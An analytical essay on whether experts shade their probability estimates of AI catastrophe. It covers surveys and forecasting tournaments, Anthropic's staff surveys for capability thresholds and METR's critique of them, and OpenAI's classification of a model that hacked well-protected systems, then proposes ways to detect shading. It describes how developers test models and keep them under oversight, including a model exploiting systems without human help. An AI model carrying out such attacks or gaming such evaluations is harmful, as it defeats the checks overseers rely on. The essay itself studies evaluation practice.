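In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. He invited about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been as a result of humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and then as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Respondents could leave out their affiliation, and Bensinger published the answers without names.

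The respondents knew that Bensinger was asking the questions, and he had said publicly that he considered the risk high. He warned that this might have influenced their answers. But he had previously predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question, and only 11 of the 19 respondents in that category did, which suggests that any effort to please him was limited.

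Another team surveyed a similar group at about the same time and received 75 replies. It asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by people misusing AI. This covers more causes than Bensinger's second question, but the median answer was only 10% and the mean 23%.

The respondents' affiliations explain part of the difference. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. MIRI staff gave his second question a mean of 80%. Without those five, the overall mean would fall from about 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%.

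The answer formats also differed. Bensinger asked for a probability, while the other team offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. This list may have led respondents to think low answers were normal. The definitions differed as well, since some of Bensinger's respondents included in their estimates a future that was good but could have been far better. Given all these differences, the higher numbers in Bensinger's survey are weak evidence that anyone shaded their answers toward his views.

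Field surveyed a broader group and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated.

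On that second statement, where 5 meant strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is large, but there were probably only seven safety researchers, since every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. People may have become worried after learning the arguments, or sought them out because they were already worried. In either case, the groups could differ this much even if everyone answered sincerely.

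### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute recruited specialists in several risks and superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and argued with each other before giving final answers. They could earn money for persuading others, and for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say.

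The 29 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds much during the tournament, even though they had a financial incentive to persuade each other.

A scoring rule would do little to discourage shading across this gap, because the penalty would be small and nobody could score the forecasts if AI did cause extinction. A superforecaster who believed 0.38% but said 3% would add about 0.0007 to her expected Brier loss, less than a tenth of what the engineer with a credence of 10% would add by saying 1%.

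Estimates varied even more within the groups than between them. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. The gap between the groups might reflect shading, with experts shading up to protect their field and superforecasters shading down to protect their reputations. But it could also arise without shading, because people who find the arguments for danger convincing are more likely to become experts in AI risk, and people who win forecasting contests may have learned to distrust predictions of dramatic change.

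Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. This counts against the idea that superforecasters always play down AI to seem sober, although someone can expect both rapid progress and little danger without contradiction.

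The panel's short-term forecasts can also be checked against what happens. The experts, superforecasters and public expected the best model at the end of 2026 to handle tasks of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively at that success rate, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute also asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Accurate forecasts about software tasks would be only indirect evidence of good judgement about such a disaster.

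Readers could easily misinterpret one result from the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each expert to predict what share of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as an ordinary probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute changed the wording after a critic objected. An expert would answer 23% if she felt sure that 23% of her colleagues would choose that scenario. She would also answer 23% if she saw a 23% chance that all of them would choose it and otherwise expected none to, and only in this second case would her answer resemble a probability of rapid progress.

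### Named statements and anonymous answers

If experts understate their fears in public, their named estimates should be lower than their anonymous ones. There was some sign of this in 2021, when a researcher who had collected about fifteen earlier estimates, many of them public and attributed to named people, found that the results of Bensinger's anonymous survey were higher than most of them. But three earlier anonymous surveys also had lower results than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone could not explain the difference.

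Another online commenter on Bensinger's results recalled two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers. The commenter noticed afterwards having given them unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years. This was unintentional, so it does not count as shading, but it is a rare first-hand report of an audience changing the number someone gave. In another survey, the same person felt uneasy that honest estimates might look strange but gave them anyway.

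In September 2026 several current and former employees of AI companies gave high estimates under their own names. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) mentions two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

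These estimates match or far exceed the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. If experts understated their estimates in public, we would expect the opposite, but the people who spoke up were not typical. Irving and Nanda appeared in the same interview series as Phuong, for which the nonprofit Palisade Research approached people through its own contacts. Palisade has published 12 of 22 interviews and says that they overrepresent safety teams and people with something to say. An anonymous poll of 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk offers a closer comparison. Their median estimate was 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The named estimates fall on both sides of that figure, and they cover different events and periods.

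Like Yudkowsky at first in the Olympiad bet, Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower bounds, so their actual estimates could be much higher. "More than 10%" is alarming enough for a campaigner to quote and low enough to defend against a sceptic. But either man may not have had a more precise estimate.

An expert's estimate can also change when it is reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade. A summary at the top of the article changes this to "this decade", which would shorten the period to little more than three years.

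Coxon claims that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he has heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, this is close to the evidence that most studies lack, because it compares public and private statements by the same person. But he did not name the executives or report any probabilities, and people can choose calmer words in an interview without changing the probability they would give if asked.

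### The effect of wording

The Forecasting Research Institute tested two ways of asking the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was nearly a million times lower, which works out to roughly 1 in 20 million.

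The effect of response format is so large that it would hide shading of a few percentage points. An expert who raises her estimate from 5% to 8% multiplies it by 1.6. If one survey asks for percentages and another for odds, the difference in format could change the results far more than any deliberate shading.

Grace doubts that the format badly distorts her results. In AI Impacts' defence of the surveys, she argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny fractions. She adds that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, so more reflection does not seem to lower answers. These points are reasonable, but none shows how AI researchers would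 answer if asked for odds of "1 in X". The odds format is not necessarily more accurate either, since its examples of rare events may pull people toward low probabilities.

The table shows how much the question and the sample vary between surveys that people often quote side by side.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
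| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A far less valuable future because AI did not do what its users wanted | 30% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Public, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |

The figure in the last row also depends on the survey. In other polling of the American public by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

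The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an expert could agree with that judgment and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

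AI researchers are just as sensitive to wording when they forecast progress. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself is unsure why the dates are 56 years apart. People have less reason to shade answers about occupations than about extinction, so the gap is a reminder that experts can contradict themselves without trying to influence anyone.

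### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Physicists can sometimes calculate a risk from an established theory, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating it as a number makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

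They also argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't justify trusting her forecasts about extinction. Researchers can check how well calibrated her 70% forecasts are, but checking her "one in a million" forecasts would take millions of them. This argument applies even if every expert is honest, so removing the incentive to shade would not answer it.

Grace replies that governments have to guess at a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully, and she would rather hear the guesses of many informed people than leave the matter to whoever is making the decision. She also thinks a survey can correct false claims about what experts believe. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough answers disprove that. But she does not want governments to act on the exact figures, which she says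 should often prompt more careful analysis instead.

Dietterich also wants careful analysis, but he thinks the surveys are a poor way to start it. He doubts that most respondents analyse the risk before answering, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. He would rather fund research on each risk and benefit. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, seems to accept both sides of the dispute. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable.

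Whether the unreliability matters depends partly on the decision threshold. An official who would pay for better monitoring of AI at any extinction risk above 0.1% would do so on either the experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If he would require companies to get a licence only at a risk above 1%, he would require it on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. An answer of one in 20 million would fall below both thresholds.

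## Estimates that trigger duties for AI developers

Several AI companies have adopted rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that link safeguards to what a model can do. When a model reaches a listed capability level, the company must add safeguards, which can delay development or release. Company employees run most of the capability tests. At Anthropic, one internal team reports on the model and a second criticises the report. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide.

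Like the engineer who wanted to keep the reservoir full, an employee who wants to avoid these duties gains by shading her estimate only if her credence is above the threshold, and she has to shade it least if her credence is just above. That is a reason to check such judgements, but it doesn't show that anyone has misstated one.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

Until early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At first, the company relied mainly on automated tests to show that its models fell short. As models began to pass those tests, it relied more on asking its own staff.

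The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on how it tested the model, describes an early survey of four technical staff. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, then said whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. All four said no. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the threshold as not reached if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

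Anthropic used the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all seven researchers said no. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 people, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool. Two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold. The rule was lenient, because Anthropic could have concluded that the model had not reached the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said it could replace a junior researcher.

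| Model | People asked | Said it could replace an entry-level researcher | Estimated productivity with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | 0 | No figure given |
| Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 7 | 0 | 1.15 to 2 times |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | 0 | Median 2 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2 already, 3 probably within three months | Median 2 times |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 already, 4 with a 50% chance within three months | Geometric mean about 4 times |

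The survey on Claude Opus 4.6 differed in several ways. Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan and carry out long tasks) could make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. The company also included lighter users, because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that lighter users may know less about what the model can do. This time it set no pass mark in advance.

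Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

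Checking only the answers on one side can bias a survey even if everyone is sincere. Suppose four of 16 people believe the model could replace a researcher, 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people tick "yes", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three believers. Contacting everyone would also have found the fourth believer, who ticked "no" by mistake.

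Anthropic said its conclusion rested primarily on this survey, but the staff's answers had limited effect on the company's duties. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard, which the model already met, and make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write reports meeting the second requirement for all clearly more capable models. An employee who wanted to spare the company work therefore had little to gain by saying "unlikely", though she might still have wanted to avoid the publicity of crossing the threshold.

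### METR's objections and Anthropic's response

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the survey because Anthropic also relied on it in a risk report. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the probability at 1% would have given the same answer as 16 people who each put it at 45%. METR recommended letting respondents enter any percentage, or adding an option below 1%.

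The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, and according to its opening sentence, staff's answers would help decide whether to rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing, the small sample and the selective follow-up to be minor problems. People might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it had seen only summaries of those exchanges.

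Anthropic also told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question again, although Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR concluded that the report should not say that no participant believed the model met the threshold. An accurate version would say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the question covered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding.

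METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, whatever their motives. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined, and suggested that this was because they remembered the earlier trial. If so, their knowledge of the subject explains their lower answers without any shading.

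METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, in the months after release, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the model's release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down.

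### Whether a model has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic had replaced the threshold by the time it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To meet the new one, a model had to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic still asked staff about replacing an entry-level researcher, a much lower threshold. Five of 18 gave answers that would previously have prompted a follow-up, almost the same share as for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the number would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", but this time it did not hold one.

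Anthropic relied less on the survey than before and based its decision mainly on daily use of the model. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this judgement after talking to employees and watching them work, and the company admitted that the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders.

The staff estimated a larger effect, a productivity gain of about fourfold compared with using no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would still not double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

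Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both figures. Redwood, which researches AI safety, complains that Anthropic did not publish the question. An employee might say "four times" because her current tasks would take four times as long without AI, even if she would never have done some of them by hand. Redwood uses a stricter question: how much faster would everyone have to work without AI to get as much done as they do now? Its best guess is about 1.55 times.

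The post estimates that if the true productivity gain were fourfold, algorithmic research with the same computing power would be 4 to the power of 0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from such research and the rest from larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a productivity gain of about 5.3 times would double the pace of overall progress. But the post considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range a fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Someone could therefore place the model on either side of Anthropic's threshold by choosing a different exponent.

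These answers do not look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. Staff who wanted to keep the model below it would have had reason to report small productivity gains, but the staff surveyed gave a figure that an outside critic considers much too high. They may not have connected the question about productivity with the threshold.

Anthropic also found that its models' scores on many benchmarks had begun improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the trend. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to advances by human researchers. It had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found the contributions smaller or different from what people had first thought. Anthropic acknowledged that examining only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Its earlier follow-up with the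 five respondents had the same weakness.

In the summary of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rates Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI research. It adds that the model's capabilities followed the expected trend and that METR's testing supported this conclusion. The summary does not mention a staff survey.

### "Cannot rule out"

A company can require evidence that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or evidence that the model is safe before going without them. Suppose a company assesses 100 models, and each has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. If the company adds safeguards only when the capability is more likely than not, it will add none, and about ten dangerous models will go without. If it adds them whenever it cannot rule the capability out, which it defines as a chance of 5% or more, all 100 models will get safeguards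 and about 90 will not need them.

The wording of a rule also changes how far an evaluator with a stake in the result has to shade her estimate to avoid triggering a duty. If she believes the chance is 60%, she can avoid a "more likely than not" rule by saying 49%. To avoid the 5% rule, she would have to go below 5%, which colleagues could more easily challenge if the test results look worrying. An evaluator who believes the chance is 6% could avoid that rule by shading slightly more than one point, but in that case the model is probably harmless. A numerical threshold makes the company's tolerance for each kind of error explicit, whereas "cannot rule out" does not, because one person might use the phrase at 1% and another only at 20%.

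These rules also affect what a company wants to find out. If it has to act only on proof of danger, it may benefit from testing less. If it has to prove safety, weak tests leave the duties in place, so it has a reason to test more, but also to choose capability tests that its model will fail. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 mixed the two approaches. It was meant to help rule out a capability, but an employee's estimate of a 45% chance that the model had it counted in favour of ruling it out.

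OpenAI used both kinds of wording for GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

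On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that Astra did meet it. In tests led by experts, the model had taken control of a computer through a well-protected browser, and had combined several flaws to gain full control of an operating system. OpenAI never gave a probability, so readers cannot tell whether its confidence rose from 5% to 95% or from 45% to 55%.

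Because the restrictions began with the weaker phrase, evaluators had less to gain by avoiding the stronger one. The readiness to accept delays is some evidence against downward shading. However, a company may also like telling customers that its model is exceptionally capable, so a high classification is not necessarily honest. The definition also left room for judgement, because OpenAI described tests on one browser and one operating system but did not explain how many systems count as "many".

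Once OpenAI had accepted the classification, Astra's release depended on whether its safeguards were good enough, so an employee who wanted an early release would have had more reason to overstate the safeguards than to understate the model's abilities. The company judged the safeguards good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a test, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

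### Risk estimates from outside panels

Capability thresholds don't specify how much harm a model would cause, and some researchers have asked outside experts to estimate it. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The estimate fell to about 0.4% if such models were accompanied by mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger AI safeguards.

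A government that required safeguards at a yearly risk of 1% would impose them under the second estimate but not under the first or third. As with forecasts of extinction, a Brier penalty would do little to discourage shading at such low probabilities. Biosecurity specialists may have the same interest as AI safety researchers in making their subject seem dangerous, so the superforecasters are a useful but imperfect comparison.

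Most of the specialists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model had already done so. Their forecasts made the danger seem more distant than it was, whereas experts trying to sound the alarm would have made it seem closer. One shared error about timing is weak evidence about their estimates of an epidemic, which nobody can check in the same way.

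SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to connect experts' estimates more closely to test results. In a pilot study published in 2025, experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. This gives everyone the same evidence and makes it easier to question an estimate that doesn't fit it. But small distortions can build up when a model multiplies several estimates. If experts overstate the probability of each step in a four-step scenario by 50%, the final risk estimate will be about five times too high.

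### What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator with enough access can check how a company asked its question, how many people answered and whether the published result matches their answers. METR found the "<50%" option, the leading table heading and the missing answer because Anthropic gave it the list of questions and details of the follow-up. Evaluators can also test the model. One group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic noted that the task's clear goal and quick feedback may have made it unusually easy to automate. But the evaluators had little time, so the model might have done better under other conditions.

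The company's explanations for its observations are harder to check. Anthropic called its interviews about the human advances behind Mythos Preview its most direct evidence that AI had not caused the acceleration, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. It gave more detail to external reviewers, who could look for contradictions in the researchers' accounts but could not observe how fast the same people would have worked without AI.

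The company being reviewed may also control what the reviewers can publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed its review, though the criticisms appeared without redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Even then, reviewers would not know what employees privately believed. An employee who thought there was a 60% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher but ticked "<50%" would submit the same answer as a colleague who thought the chance was 1%.

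## Detecting shading and asking in ways that reduce it

Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that the dam will fail within ten years. Five say 25% and five say 5%. They may all be honest, or they may all believe 15%, with half adding ten points to get the reservoir drained and half subtracting ten to keep it full. The safety official can't tell which from the estimates alone.

Each probability an expert states is the sum of a credence and an amount of shading. Someone who sees only the total cannot separate the two with better statistics, because whatever amount of shading he suspects, some set of credences would fit the answers. To learn more, he has to change something that affects shading but not credences, or ask questions whose answers he can check.

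### Announcing different audiences

The official could vary who the engineers think will use their estimates. He might tell a randomly chosen half that he will act on their answers, and tell the rest that theirs will stay in a closed archive for 30 years. Both groups should have similar credences, so a large difference between their answers would show that the announcement changed what people said. To avoid deceiving anyone, he would have to keep both promises.

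Murrie and Boccaccini's court experts knew which side they were on before they read the files, which may have changed what they believed as well as what they reported. An official could reduce this problem by waiting until the engineers have finished their analysis to tell them who will use their estimates.

The comparison shows only differences between the estimates engineers give the two audiences. If they exaggerate by five points to both, the official will find no difference. He may also find none if one camp shades its estimates up for him and the other shades down, because the shifts can cancel out. To avoid this, he should ask beforehand which decision each engineer favours and compare answers within each camp.

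He also needs a lot of engineers. If their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, he needs about 63 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points, he needs about 250. Few subjects have that many experts, but AI does. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents.

### Comparing public and anonymous answers

A researcher could ask the same experts for a public estimate and then an anonymous one. If an expert's two numbers differ and she has not changed her mind, at least one was not her credence. But pairing the answers requires tracking who gave them, and an expert who realises this may not feel anonymous. The researcher could instead compare group averages. If 40 engineers average 8% in public and 14% in an anonymous poll a week later, some of them probably shaded their estimates, though the researcher cannot tell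 which engineers did.

Matching public and anonymous estimates are less informative than differing ones, because an expert may shade both. An engineer who wants the reservoir drained has the same reason to exaggerate in an anonymous poll as in public if the official will act on the result. She may also repeat her public number to avoid feeling like a hypocrite.

### Looking for answers at the threshold

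If engineers know that the official will act at 50%, those who want the reservoir drained may say 50% when they believe 30% or 40%. Too many answers would then fall at 50% and too few just below it. But people also often say 50% because it is a round number, so an official who wants to detect shading would do better to announce a threshold that isn't round, such as 37%.

Suppose 200 engineers have credences spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A fifth of them want the reservoir drained if their credence is above 20%, so those with credences between 20% and 37% say 37% to get it drained. If everyone were honest, about two engineers would say 37%. With shading, about nine would, and fewer than expected would give answers between 20% and 37%. The official could conclude that some engineers had shaded their estimates, but he could not pick out the two who really believed 37%.

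This works only if the engineers know the threshold and expect him to take their numbers at face value. He also has to collect exact numbers. Nobody could look for a cluster in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, because everyone who put the probability below 50% ticked the same box.

### Scoring the same people on other questions

Researchers can score a person's forecasts about the next few years long before they can score the same person's estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores such short-term forecasts on 38 questions from the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament.

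AI experts predicted too little progress, the opposite of what one might expect if they exaggerate to make their field seem important. On average, they gave a 24.6% probability to what happened on four measures of AI ability, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For one of the four, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters gave 2.3%.

On green technology, both groups predicted too much progress. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. This pattern could arise without shading, since domain experts may have too much faith in new technology generally,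 or people who expect a technology to matter may be more likely to study it.

A good record on such questions does not prove that a forecaster is honest about extinction, because she has less reason to shade forecasts that will soon be checked and may have no stake in them at all. Records also take a long time to build. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to reliably tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and the tournament's next batch will not resolve until 2030. Annual surveys, such as the one analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, could provide more questions sooner.

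### Why more experts do not help

Averaging many estimates usually improves accuracy because people's individual errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the resolved questions.

Suppose experts' credences are centred on the correct probability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every expert reports a probability five points higher than their credence. The average of *n* answers then has a typical error of √(5² + 10²/*n*) points.

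| Number of experts | Typical error if all are honest | Typical error if all add five points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A larger survey can be more misleading because it looks more precise. With 25 experts, the 95% confidence interval extends about four points on either side of the average and would contain the correct probability about 30% of the time. With 400 experts, it extends only one point on either side and would almost never contain the correct probability.

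When two camps shade in opposite directions, the gap between their estimates can grow without changing the average. Suppose one camp believes the probability is 20% and an equally large camp believes it is 10%. If the first adds five points and the second subtracts five, they report 25% and 5%. The average is still 15%, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. This won't mislead an official who uses only the average, but a journalist writing about the disagreement will think it is twice as large as it is.

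The average is correct only because the camps are the same size. If 70% of the panel belonged to the more worried camp, shading in opposite directions would raise the average by two points. Whoever chooses the panel therefore influences how much of the shading cancels out.

### Anonymous panels, averages and medians

An official could keep each engineer's estimate secret and publish only a combined figure. Campaigners could not then quote an engineer or punish her for her number, so she would have no reason to shade it to protect her reputation. But she could still exaggerate to influence the official's decision, without anyone asking her to explain her estimate.

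Averaging also reduces each engineer's influence. Suppose the official sets the repair budget according to the average of 25 estimates, and a later test lets him pay each engineer for accuracy. The stake that led a single engineer to add five points would lead each of the 25 to add only 0.2. (Paying one engineer 25 times as much would achieve the same reduction.) But if nobody can score the estimates, an engineer loses nothing by exaggerating and may do it for even a tiny amount of influence. Averaging would then spread the shading across the panel without reducing it.

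Using the median instead of the average removes one reason to exaggerate. Suppose an engineer believes 30%, her nine colleagues all say 10%, and she wants the panel's answer to be as close as possible to her own. If the official uses the average, she should say 100%, which raises the average from 12% to 19%. If he uses the median, she gains nothing by saying more than 30%. Hervé Moulin, an economist, proved a general version of this result in 1980.

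Taking the median of the experts' estimates does not help if an expert wants the official to act on a higher number than she believes. If her credence is below the median, she can still raise the median by giving an answer above it. And if every expert adds five points, the median rises by five.

### Paying experts to predict each other

Random prices and payments that offset an expert's stake work only if someone eventually learns what happened. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method for questions that nobody will be able to resolve. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look for the truth, she should look for it too. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer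 as the natural one for such forecasters to converge on.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 members of the public. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One randomly chosen group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery.

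| Median error, relative to the lottery group's average | Central estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

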